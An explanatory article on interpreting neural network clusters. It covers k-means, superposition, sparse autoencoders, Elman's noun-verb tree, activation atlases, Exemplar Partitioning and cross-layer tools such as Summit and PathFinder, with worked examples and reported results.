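# Interpreting neural network clusters by their connections to the previous layer

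## What a cluster is and why its meaning can be unclear

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the numbers that govern each step, but nobody writes down what the lists in the middle mean. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work this out, and clustering is one of their common tools. They run many inputs through a trained network, record the numbers that appear inside it, and use an algorithm to group similar ones. They then have to decide what each group represents. They usually do this by inspection, looking at the inputs in a group and naming what they have in common. They can also work backwards from the group to the activity in the previous layer that produced it.

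### Layers, weights and the residual stream

A layer consists of units, or neurons. For a given input each unit produces one number, its activation, and the activations of all the units in a layer form that layer's activation vector. To compute its activation, a unit multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinearity. A common nonlinearity is ReLU, which keeps a positive total as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. In symbols, the activation of unit *j* is

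a_j = ReLU(w_j1·x_1 + w_j2·x_2 + … + w_jn·x_n + b_j)

where the x's are the previous layer's activations, the w's are the weights and b_j is the bias. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a case with three units in the earlier layer, whose activations are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and no bias. One unit in the next layer has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Its total is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, or 0.666, and since this is positive ReLU leaves it alone. Nearly all of it comes from the third earlier unit. Another unit in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its total is negative and its activation is zero. A bias shifts the point at which a unit switches on: with a bias of −1, the unit that reached 0.666 would also have been silent.

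Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a different layout. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate vector for each one. Every layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream, and describe it as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer makes two additions. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then applies weighted sums and a nonlinearity to each token on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer ℓ as

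h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

with h_0 for the token's original vector.

This changes what "the previous layer" means. Whatever layer 3 adds to the stream is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it, so a unit in layer 20 can depend directly on layer 3. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of any later layer to get "virtual weights" between the two. Anyone tracing a transformer unit back to its sources therefore has to consider every earlier layer and, because of attention, earlier tokens.

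### How k-means forms groups

The best-known clustering algorithm is k-means. The user chooses the number of groups, *k*, and a starting centroid for each. The algorithm then assigns every point to its nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of the points assigned to it, and repeats the two steps until no point changes group.

In this example, a layer has two units, so each of six inputs, A to F, produces an activation vector that is a point in the plane. *k* is 2, and the centroids start on A and C, which is a poor choice because those two points are close together. The table gives the squared distance from each point to each centroid.

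| Input | Activation vector | Round 1: to (0, 0) and (1, 3) | Round 2: to (1, 0) and (6.25, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 and 10 | 1 and 75.1 |
| B | (2, 0) | 4 and 10 | 1 and 54.1 |
| C | (1, 3) | 10 and 0 | 9 and 36.6 |
| D | (7, 6) | 85 and 45 | 72 and 0.6 |
| E | (9, 6) | 117 and 73 | 100 and 7.6 |
| F | (8, 9) | 145 and 85 | 130 and 12.1 |

In round 1, A and B go to one group and C, D, E and F to the other. The new centroids are the averages of these groups, (1, 0) and (6.25, 6). In round 2, C is nearer to (1, 0), so it joins A and B. The averages are now (1, 1) for A, B and C and (8, 7) for D, E and F. No point changes group in round 3, so the algorithm stops. The sum of squared distances from the points to their own group's average falls from 58.75 in the first grouping to 16 in the last.

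The arithmetic is the same for a layer with thousands of units, but nobody can check the result by eye. The algorithm returns *k* groups whether or not the data contain *k* natural ones. Increasing *k* can always reduce the distances further, until every input is its own group. The algorithm can also produce different groups from different starting points. A boundary between two clusters may therefore reflect the analyst's settings as much as anything in the network.

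### Three things called clusters

Researchers use the word "cluster" for three different objects.

An activation cluster is a set of inputs whose activation vectors in one layer lie close together, like A, B and C above. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, look for such clusters in image classifiers. They first divide each unit's activations by its largest absolute activation, so that units with a wide range do not dominate the distances. They then cluster the results with HDBSCAN, which copes with noisy data and does not need the number of clusters in advance. One cluster groups images of sulphur butterflies, and two networks with different designs produce similar versions of it. *Cluster Paths* (2025) extends the idea to several layers by clustering each layer separately and describing an input by the sequence of clusters it passes through.

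A unit cluster is a set of neurons or features that behave alike or have similar connections. Its members are parts of the network, and the inputs are used only to compare them. *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (2018) clusters the hidden units of a small network that recognises handwritten digits in 14 by 14 pixel images. At the coarsest level, the units form four clusters. One of the four divides into three smaller clusters, and one of those divides into two, so the number of clusters depends on the level chosen.

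"Cluster" can also mean a subgroup of the inputs that strongly activate a single unit. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) take the 100 images that most activate one unit of an image classifier and group them with k-means. For one unit, the images fall into shaggy dogs and mazes. *NeuronScope* (2026) similarly separates the texts that activate one neuron in a language model into groups with different meanings.

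The label of an activation cluster names a property that the inputs share, and the label of a unit cluster names a role that the units share. The label of a subgroup names only one of the things a unit responds to.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

The dog-and-maze unit is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated properties. Such units are common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context.

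The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, or the unit or direction that represents it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced the idea with small networks trained on artificial data, in one case with five features in two dimensions. It found that superposition appears when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. One workable arrangement gives the colours three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart. The reading for each colour is how far the vector extends in that colour's direction. If only red is present, at strength 1, the red reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. If red and blue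 are both present at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present at that strength, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. The readings are exact when only one colour is present and get worse as colours overlap, which is why sparsity matters. The plane's two axes are the layer's two units, and three directions cannot all lie along two axes, so at least one unit must respond to more than one colour.

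The structure of transformers gives some reason to expect this kind of crowding. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers therefore outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one. But superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic units arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

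Two tools are meant to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model trained to approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. A transcoder is similar, but it uses a few active features to predict an MLP block's output from its input, so that fixed weights can link features in different layers. Like k-means clusters, the features from both tools come without labels.

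### Why several names can fit the same members

In the example above, k-means outputs a list, "A, B and C", with a centroid at (1, 1). The output doesn't describe what the three inputs share. A person or a language model has to supply that description, and usually more than one fits. A cluster of handwritten sevens that all have a bar and a stroke could stand for the digit, the bar, the stroke, or the two marks together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, classify clustering as a primitive form of explanation. One can test it by checking how well an input's cluster predicts the network's behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the network produces that behaviour. A cluster can pass such a test whichever description it is given, because the test uses only the list of members.

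The doubt about a name can arise in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

Two properties may always occur together. In *Inceptionism* (2015), Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka started from random noise and adjusted it step by step until an image classifier labelled it a dumbbell. Each dumbbell in the resulting pictures had a muscular arm attached. The researchers guessed that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. If so, the training images can't separate "dumbbell" from "dumbbell with arm", since both names fit every dumbbell image. A photograph of a dumbbell lying on the floor might separate them. It is also possible that the network never learned the distinction, in which case the narrower name is wrong.

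A polysemantic unit poses a different problem, because each name fits only some of its members. Dreyer and colleagues show a unit that responds to lipstick and to boars. An observer who sees mostly lipstick among the strongest examples may miss the boars, and one who sees both may invent a vague category to cover them. The remedy is to split the members before naming them, but how far to split them is a matter of judgement. Another unit in their paper responds to white spots on dark round objects and on birds' wings, which could count as one property or two. An activation cluster can have the same problem if *k* is too small and the algorithm merges groups that the network keeps separate.

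A cluster's meaning is hardest to identify when it is a property that no observer thought to look for. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. They found ten features that track the number of characters since the last line break. In one prompt, two of them were active on the word "called", one covering roughly characters 35 to 55 of a line and the other 45 to 65. The words that activate such a feature share only their position on the line, which a reader will hardly notice in a list of excerpts, especially if the display has removed the original line breaks. The researchers first tested for quantities other than the ones the model represents cleanly, and made little progress until they traced how the features feed into one another. T-Tech's *Chasing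 the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar features in openly available models, including one in Llama 3.1 that peaks near the 62nd character. Automatically generated labels for these features often sounded plausible but missed their link to position. Barez and colleagues also allow that a network may use some concepts for which people have no word.

### Where evidence about meaning comes from

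Four kinds of evidence can help to choose between names.

Most studies start with a cluster's members, because they are easy to collect and show. Examining them is enough to reject a name that fits few of them, but not to choose between names that fit them all.

The flow between two clusters in neighbouring layers is the number of inputs that fall in both. If most of a cluster's members come from two earlier clusters whose meaning is known, that narrows down what the later cluster can mean. *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation* (2021) turns these counts into transition probabilities and draws them as a graph for a whole class of images or for a single image. However, two clusters can share most of their inputs without the first having caused the second.

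Contributions and weights describe the computation more directly. A contribution is the part of a unit's input that comes from one earlier unit on one example. In the simplest case, it is the weight times the earlier unit's activation. In Feucht and Bau's example, the third earlier unit contributes 0.606 of the total of 0.666. The weights are the same for every input, and one can read them without running the network. *Zoom In* (2020), an essay that set out a programme for this kind of work on image networks, argued that the connections between neurons reveal meaningful algorithms. But a large weight matters only when the earlier unit is active. In Feucht and Bau's example, the weight of −4.50 would contribute nothing on an input where the earlier unit's activation is zero.

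Effects on later layers show how the network uses a cluster or unit. Researchers usually test this by removing or increasing a unit's activity and measuring how the output changes. Feucht and Bau describe a scene classifier in which removing one unit, labelled "snow", lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. That fits the label, though removing a unit for white slopes might have produced the same drop. Gurnee and colleagues got a more specific result when they removed the part of the activation vector that carries the character count. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere.

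## The view that a cluster's members show what it represents

The argument for inspecting the members of an activation cluster is that the rest of the network will probably treat them alike. In a simple layered network, each layer's only information about an input is the activation vector of the layer before. If two inputs produce nearly the same vector, later layers have little to distinguish them by and will usually give them similar outputs. A property that the cluster's members share is therefore a reasonable guess at what the cluster represents. The guess can fail, because a later layer can magnify a small difference between two vectors. But the network produces the vectors, not the observer, so if the clusters match categories that people recognise, that match needs an explanation.

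### Nouns and verbs in a recurrent network

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, found such a match in a small recurrent network. A recurrent network takes in a sequence one item at a time, and its hidden layer (the layer between input and output) receives a copy of its own previous activations along with each new item. Elman's network had 150 hidden units and was trained only to predict the next word. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words and joined them into one stream without breaks. Each word was encoded as 31 digits, with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. This made every pair of words equally different, so the encoding did not mark "boy" and "girl" as related.

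After training, Elman fixed the weights, ran the stream through once more and saved the hidden layer's activation vector at every word. He averaged the vectors for each word and grouped the 29 averages by hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by joining the most similar items into small groups and then joining those into larger ones. The main division in the tree separated verbs from nouns. The verbs divided into those that always take an object, those that sometimes do and those that never do. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate things, and the animate ones into people and animals. Food and breakable objects had their own branches. Nobody had given the network these categories, but they help with prediction. "Boy" and "girl" come before the same verbs, so similar hidden states work for both.

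Elman then invented a word, "zog". He gave it a code that the network had never received, put it in place of "man" in 10,000 new sentences and ran them through the network with the weights still fixed. The average vector for "zog" had the same position relative to the other words as the one for "man". Training had never adjusted the weights from the digit for "zog", so its position must have come from the words before it. The description "words that occur where a noun for a person can" therefore fits "zog" as well as the cluster's original members.

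Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that averaging the vectors carried a risk. A hidden vector depends heavily on the preceding words, and "boy" and "girl" follow the same kinds of words, so their averages could be similar even if the network had learned nothing. Elman answered by clustering all of the roughly 27,000 vectors individually. No occurrence of any word fell in another word's branch, and the numerical results indicated the same tree above the level of single words. This rules out averaging as the source of the tree, although Elman reported no comparison with an untrained network. A follow-up paper, *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried many ways of clustering the hidden vectors and got similar results. The clusters appeared to be implicit in the statistics of the training sequences. A good predictor should pick up those statistics, but if the categories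 are already in the text, the tree can't show how much the network has added to them.

Researchers can check their interpretation of a cluster by using a task whose structure is fully known. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained the same kind of network on strings from a finite-state grammar, a small set of rules that fixes which symbols may come next. The network learned to recognise the grammar's strings perfectly. Its hidden-layer clusters carried information about the whole path taken through the grammar so far when that information mattered for predicting the next symbol.

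Elman was careful about what his labels meant, because the network had learned only from the order of words and had no contact with people, animals or plates. He repeated James McClelland's comparison to learning a language from the radio. Elman described the cluster of "lion", "dragon" and "monster" as large animals, but the program that generated the sentences had no category for size. It had a category for aggressors, with "dragon" and "monster" as its examples, and aggressors could smash fragile things and eat people. Both labels fit the members, and we need the list of sentence patterns to see that the network could only have learned something like "aggressors".

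### Photographs, digits and sums

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, applied the same idea to InceptionV1, an image classifier. They ran a million photographs through the network and took one activation vector from a random position in each. They laid the vectors out on a plane with similar ones close together, cut the plane into a grid and averaged the vectors in each cell. For each average they generated a picture that would produce roughly that activation. They also tried k-means, but found the pictures made from its centroids harder to interpret, which they describe as a subjective judgement.

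One of the generated pictures resembled both the red stitching on a baseball and the teeth and pink mouth of a shark. If the network used the same activity for both, adding a baseball to an image should make it more likely to answer "shark". The researchers pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the top answer changed to "great white shark". They tried ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and the answer changed to the intended class about 40% of the time. This is far from full control, but the researchers predicted the effect by looking at pictures of a layer's activity.

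Bäuerle and colleagues tested whether different people would give the same cluster the same name. They sent a set of clusters, with the labels removed, to eight machine-learning practitioners, who mostly agreed. Some of the clusters differed from the network's output categories. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the first layer had separate clusters for ones that lean left, lean right and stand upright. In a late layer of a photograph classifier, one cluster consisted of people holding fish. Almost all the training photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, showed people holding one, so inspecting the cluster exposed a fault in the data. But the cluster has the same ambiguity as the dumbbell example, since it could represent the fish, the person or the two together. The researchers accept that a name everyone agrees on may still not match what the network responds to. They also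 note that a concept missing from the sampled inputs can't form a cluster, even if the network has learned it.

Fraser (2023), in *How are activations in a transformer clustered together*, studied a transformer that adds four-digit numbers. Fraser picks one sum and one stage of the computation, finds the sums whose activation vectors are nearest, and looks for what they share. If the nearest neighbours of 2345 + 1432 share only the fact that their tens digits add up to 7, that stage probably handles the tens digits. If the neighbours of another sum share only a carry from the column to the right, the stage probably handles the carry. Fraser reports that the network handles the two in separate steps. Inspection works well here because arithmetic limits what the neighbours could share, and anyone who can add can list the possibilities.

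### Two thousand clusters in a language model

Nobody has such a list for a language model. A 2026 experiment tested whether plain k-means would still give readable groups in one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The data came from 50,000 documents, each cut to 512 tokens. Recording the residual stream at layer 20 for every token except the first gave nearly 25 million vectors. The clusters were fitted to a random million of these, with the overall average subtracted and each vector scaled to length 1. The algorithm first formed 64 clusters, then went through five rounds of splitting every cluster in two, which gave 64 × 2⁵ = 2,048.

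Even the first 64 clusters made sense to a reader, and included clusters of nouns, verbs, adjectives, place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. The noun cluster split into physical things and social or abstract ones, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. At the finest level, three clusters all consisted of the word "in". One had it after a verb, another in medical text, and the third at the start of a sentence. These clusters would look identical in a list of tokens, so a reader has to see the surrounding text to tell them apart. Other splits had no clear meaning, such as the division of the verb cluster into two halves that both contained "is", "was", "are" and "be".

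To avoid relying on one person's impressions, the experimenter tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, could tell a real cluster from a decoy. In each of 500 trials, Gemini saw two sets of 20 snippets, each with one token marked. In one set, the marked tokens were the 20 nearest the centroid of a single cluster. The decoy set had one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. Gemini picked the real cluster about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the real sets came from features of an SAE for the same model and layer, it was right about 79% of the time. Accuracy was nearly as high with 64 clusters as with 2,048.

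The comparison with the SAE is unfair, as the experimenter conceded, because the two methods' 20 best examples came from very different numbers of candidates.

| Groups | Candidates per group, on average | The 20 best as a share of them |
|---|---|---|
| 64 clusters | about 161,000 | about 0.01% |
| 2,048 clusters | about 5,000 | about 0.4% |
| 65,536 SAE features | about 39 | about 51% |

The judge therefore saw half of everything a typical SAE feature responded to, including weak responses that are often hard to interpret, but only the most typical members of a cluster. This selection also limits what the 97% means for the clusters. With 64 clusters, the judge saw 20 members out of 161,000, and a cluster's most typical members can misrepresent the rest. The decoys were also easy to reject because they came from 20 unrelated clusters. A set in which every marked token is "in" stands out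 from such a mixture whatever the cluster represents. Decoys from neighbouring clusters would have tested whether a reader can find the cluster's boundary.

In the experiment's other test, the experimenter stopped the model at the last token of a prompt, replaced the activation vector after layer 20 with one pointing in the direction of a cluster's centroid, and let the model continue. The replacement was as far from the overall average as the original vector, so only the direction changed.

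In one case, the prompt ended with "import java", the start of a line of code, and the cluster consisted of the token "org" in similar lines. Without the change, the model continued with a package whose name starts with "java". With it, the model wrote ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier", which belongs after "org", and then imported another "org" package. In the other case, the prompt stopped mid-sentence after "was", and the cluster consisted of full stops at the ends of sentences. The changed model produced a capital letter, as if a new sentence had begun.

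These results support the readings better than the judge's score does, because they show that the centroid has the effect one would expect from the cluster's name. However, there are only two results, with no count of how often the method fails. They also don't rule out similar readings. The cluster could represent the token "org", the first part of a package name or a family of Java libraries, and all three would lead to much the same continuation. Replacing the whole vector can't distinguish between them, because it changes everything the layer holds about that token at once.

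### Exemplar Partitioning

In the Qwen experiment the number of clusters was a choice made in advance. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, fixes a distance instead, and the number of clusters follows from the data. The method compares activation vectors by direction. Vectors in the residual stream share a large common component, which makes almost any two of them point in similar directions. Rumbelow therefore estimates a centre μ from a sample, subtracts it from each activation vector *a*, and scales the result to length 1:

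φ(a) = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖

The distance between two such vectors is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The user chooses a percentile *p*, and the algorithm sets the threshold so that about *p* per cent of sampled pairs are closer than the threshold. A small *p* gives many narrow clusters, which Rumbelow calls regions.

The vectors then arrive in a stream. A vector within the threshold of an existing exemplar joins the region of the nearest one. Any other vector becomes the exemplar of a new region. Each exemplar is a real activation, so a researcher can look up the text that produced it. Exemplars never move. Rumbelow rejected the usual moving centroids because they often drifted towards the overall average and absorbed most of the vectors. The process ends when a whole batch, normally 16,384 vectors, adds no new exemplar.

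The regions this procedure forms depend on the order in which the vectors arrive. For example, five vectors in a plane might arrive at angles of 10, 25, 50, 35 and 70 degrees, in that order, with a threshold of 30 degrees. The vector at 10 becomes the first exemplar, and the one at 25 joins it. The one at 50 is 40 degrees from that exemplar, so it starts a second region, which the vectors at 35 and 70 then join. If the vector at 35 arrives first instead, its region takes in those at 10, 25 and 50, and only the one at 70 falls outside it.

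Rumbelow measured how much this matters by building dictionaries from the same text in five different orders, for layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. She paired up the regions of different builds and took the cosine between their average directions, which is 1 when they coincide. Regions with many members that point in similar directions were the most stable. The score for predicting this is

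D = log₁₀(n·c²)

where *n* is the number of members and *c* their coherence, the length of the average of their scaled vectors. A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.5 scores 2.4, and one with five members and a coherence of 0.9 scores 0.6. Among the fifth of regions with the highest scores, the average cosine was between 0.80 and 0.83. Among the lowest fifth it was between 0.59 and 0.62. A researcher can therefore set the unreliable regions aside before trying to name any. But a cosine of 0.8 still means an angle of about 37 degrees, so even the better regions shift noticeably from one build to the next.

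The best evidence that the regions correspond to nameable concepts comes from AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts such as "biographical information about a person". Each concept comes with 144 training texts, half of which contain it, and 72 test texts. For each concept, Rumbelow used the training texts to pick the region that best separated the two halves. A text's score was the highest similarity between any of its tokens and the region. The results are in AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The regions came from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B.

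| Detector | Use of the labelled texts | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | trains an intervention for each concept | 0.965 |
| Linear probe | fits a direction for each concept | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, region averages | picks one of 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | fits a classifier to the words in the text | 0.931 |
| SAE, best feature | picks one of about 16,000 features | 0.911 |
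| Exemplar Partitioning, exemplars | picks one of 5,796 regions | 0.832 |
| SAE, feature paired with the concept beforehand | none | 0.755 |

A region's average does almost as well as a probe that fits a new direction to the labels, and better than the best SAE feature. Building the regions took about 3.6 million tokens, against 4 billion for training the SAE. However, the bag of words, which ignores the network's activations and uses only which words a text contains, scores 0.931. Many of these concepts are evidently recognisable from vocabulary, so a region could do well by responding to certain words. The test also involves finding a region to match a given name, whereas someone inspecting a region has to find the name. At this setting, the exemplar represents its region much less well than the average does, which matters for inspection because the exemplar is the one member that a researcher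 can trace to a definite piece of text.

Rumbelow also tried to interpret regions in 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a known secret word without ever using it. She took activations only at two fixed formatting tokens that open each of the model's turns, so a region's meaning could not be inferred from its tokens. She listed the regions that each fine-tuned model reached but the original did not, and ranked the whole vocabulary by similarity to each region's average. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one region had the secret word among its top four.

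Knowing which region to read is harder. A rule that selected only the two regions with the greatest excess of activations from the fine-tuned model found the secret word in 13 models. In the model whose secret was "chair", the region with the greatest excess pointed to "Sure" and "OK". The experiment shows that an unlabelled region can have a definite and checkable meaning, although Rumbelow found it by comparing the region's average with the vocabulary, not by looking for what the members had in common.

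### What finer clusters leave out

When a cluster seems too broad, the obvious remedy is to divide it. Rumbelow tested this on 300 short prompts that each contain a number and two different colours, such as "40 (blue) red". With a wide threshold, the activations at the last token formed three regions, one for each final colour. With a narrower one they formed six, one for each ordered pair of colours. In a second version with 200 prompts, yellow appeared only in brackets. The wide threshold gave a region for red and one for blue, and the narrow one gave four:

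- blue in brackets, then red
- yellow in brackets, then red
- red in brackets, then blue
- yellow in brackets, then blue

Yellow affects how both of the wide regions divide, but it has no region of its own. An observer who looks at the wide regions will name them "red" and "blue" and miss yellow, which can be found in two places among the narrow regions, each time combined with something else.

Rumbelow explains this by treating an activation as a weighted sum of features. Wide regions group activations by their heaviest feature, and narrower thresholds split those groups by lighter features. Each step multiplies the number of regions. Ten colours, two languages and three grammatical roles make 15 features, but separating every combination takes 60 regions. A feature that is always lighter than the features it occurs with gets its own regions only after the heavier ones have been separated,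 and by then the dictionary may be too large to read.

A concept scattered over several regions may be more than one feature in the network. A model might have one representation of happiness for sunny days and another for good food, and a method that merged them would misrepresent the model. Clustering alone can't distinguish this case from one where the method has split a single feature. The distances to other regions preserve some of the information that the nearest region leaves out. In the colour prompts, with three regions, the nearest always matched the final colour, the second-nearest the colour in brackets, and the third the absent colour.

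### Clusters and sparse autoencoders

An SAE is meant to avoid this multiplication, since yellow in brackets and red at the end could each have a feature of its own. That is an advantage if activations really are sums of a few features. The usual sign that an SAE works is that its sums come close to the original vectors, which researchers measure as explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (squared distances from the reconstructions) / (squared distances from the overall average)

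K-means can be tested the same way, using each cluster's centroid as the reconstruction of every vector in it. For the six points A to F clustered earlier, the squared distances from the overall average, (4.5, 4), total 143.5, and the squared distances from each point to its cluster's final centroid total 16. The two clusters therefore explain 1 − 16/143.5, or 89%, of the variance. K-means works like an SAE that can use only one feature for each vector, always at the same strength.

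A small weekend experiment compared k-means with SAEs on Pythia-70M, a language model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. It used about 4,000 and 16,000 clusters, matching the sizes of the SAEs. K-means explained between 72 and 87% of the variance, which was comparable to basic SAEs, while better ones often exceeded 90%. The author had first reported up to 90% for k-means using a different definition of explained variance, and correcting this removed much of the apparent advantage. Another researcher ran a similar comparison on GPT-2 and got about 87% for k-means with 3,072 clusters and about 95% for an SAE using 32 features at a time.

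SAEs reconstruct activations better, but a method that assigns each activation to a single cluster achieves most of the same score. A high score therefore doesn't show that activations are sums of sparse features, since an SAE might get much of its score by finding groups of similar activations. The result also doesn't show that activations fall into natural clusters. The author tried k-means on random data too, and tentatively reported scores of 70 to 85%, from code he had not checked. Random points spread evenly over 512 dimensions could not give that figure, because 16,000 clusters can explain at most about 4% of their variance. Either the figure is a mistake, or the random data varied mainly along a few directions. When data varies mainly along a few directions, a method can score well by getting those right, whether or not its clusters or features mean anything. The author concluded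 that the comparison was not evidence for or against SAEs.

The size of the model may also matter. In a small model, an activation may mostly reflect which token is present, and a single cluster can capture that. One researcher who discussed the result expected activations in larger models to belong to several clusters at once, so that a sum of features would describe them better. Rumbelow measured how much information a single label keeps in Gemma-2-2B, which is more than thirty times the size of Pythia-70M. She trained classifiers to predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment or topic, from the share of its tokens in each region. With 203 regions, they reached 82% of the accuracy of classifiers that used the activations themselves, and with 20,295 regions they reached 90.5%. Region labels thus keep most of the information relevant to these tasks, but closing about half of the remaining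 accuracy gap took a hundred times as many regions.

The two methods also mostly pick out different groups of tokens. For each region and each SAE feature in the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, Rumbelow took up to 100 of the highest-scoring tokens and measured the overlap. With 203 regions, about one region in five had a close match among the SAE features. Even with 20,295 regions, only 6.7% of the SAE features had a close match among the regions. Rumbelow warns that a low overlap does not prove that either method misses a concept the other finds. But someone naming a layer's clusters will usually look at different examples from someone naming its SAE features, so they can arrive at different lists of what the layer represents even if both read their examples correctly.

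## The view that a cluster is known by the earlier clusters that feed it

K-means clusters, Rumbelow's regions and SAE features each describe a single layer. But the members of a cluster also belonged to clusters in the previous layer, and those earlier clusters may have clearer names. When a cluster is ambiguous, such as the one of people holding fish, it might help to know what the network had separated one layer earlier.

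### Tools that linked units across layers

The first tools of this kind connected neurons rather than groups of inputs. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes CNNVis, which draws an image classifier as a graph of neuron clusters. CNNVis averages each neuron's activation over the training images of each class and groups neurons whose averages are similar. It then links groups in successive layers through the weights between their neurons. It averages positive and negative weights separately because strong weights of opposite sign, such as 0.8 and −0.8, could cancel out and hide a connection.

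*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) links the channels of InceptionV1, the classifier used for the activation atlases. A channel is a unit that applies the same weights at every position in an image. For each image and each channel, Summit finds the five channels in the previous layer that most influence it. It then counts how often each earlier channel is among the five across all the images of a class.

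Almost every training photograph of a tench shows a person holding the fish, and one channel in the graph for the tench class seems to detect hands holding fish. Its main inputs are channels for scales, for people and for fish. The earliest layers in the graph have detectors for fingers, hands and people, while the first fish and scale detectors appear only in a middle layer. Hohman and colleagues found no people detectors in the graph for lionfish, which have venomous spines and which people don't normally hold. The connections therefore suggest that "person holding a fish" is a better name for the tench channel than "fish". Researchers still have to name the earlier channels by inspecting them, but "scales" and "person" are easier to recognise than a mixture of the two.

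### Counting shared inputs

İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022), in *PathFinder*, apply the idea to activation clusters. They run the training inputs through a trained network, record the activation vectors and cluster each layer separately with k-means, so every input has one cluster number per layer. The flow F between two clusters in successive layers is the number of inputs they share.

The method does not use the weights. İrsoy and Alpaydın draw the flows as a Sankey diagram, in which each cluster is a block and each flow is a band whose width is proportional to its count. A chain of wide bands from the first layer to the output is a "decision path", a usual route to an answer. Thin bands represent unusual inputs. They advise starting with too many clusters rather than too few, because it is harder to notice that different activations have been forced into one cluster than that one cluster has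 been split in two.

### Zeros, hats and pen strokes

Their first example is a classifier of handwritten digits with three hidden layers, trained on 60,000 images. They made 30 clusters in the second hidden layer and 15 in the third, and left out the first layer because they expected it to contain only basic image filters. Four clusters in the second layer feed cluster 7 in the third, which leads to the answer "zero". The average image of each shows a different way of writing the digit. The routes through these four clusters account for 27.0, 24.9, 23.2 and 22.2% of the zeros, or 97.3% in all.

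Cluster 7 therefore represents the digit, not one style of writing it. Someone could learn this by looking at enough of its members, but the flows also show that the second layer separates the styles and the third brings them together. Some of this merging happens because the second layer is divided into 30 clusters, about three per digit, and the third into only 15, or one or two per digit. Styles have to merge even if the third layer keeps them as distinct as the second does. Using 30 clusters in both layers would be a fairer test.

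The thin bands also help a researcher find atypical images to check. Cluster 3 in the third layer consists mainly of sixes, but a thin band runs from it to the answer "zero". The images in that band are atypical zeros, and the researcher can pick them out without naming any cluster.

Each input belongs to exactly one cluster per layer, so the bands that enter a cluster are always alternatives, such as different styles of zero. Channels can be active together, so Summit can show that one channel depends on scales, a person and a fish in the same photograph. Bands between clusters can show such a combination only if a single earlier cluster already contains it.

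The second example is a network that assigns 40 labels to photographs of celebrities' faces from the CelebA collection. İrsoy and Alpaydın made 100 clusters in the second hidden layer and 20 in the third. Most of the flow to the label "hat" comes from cluster 6 in the third layer. They took five random members of this cluster and found that each came from a different cluster in the second layer. One of those earlier clusters contains faces turned slightly to the right, some with hats and some without. The researchers expected this mix because clusters nearer the input should have more varied contents.

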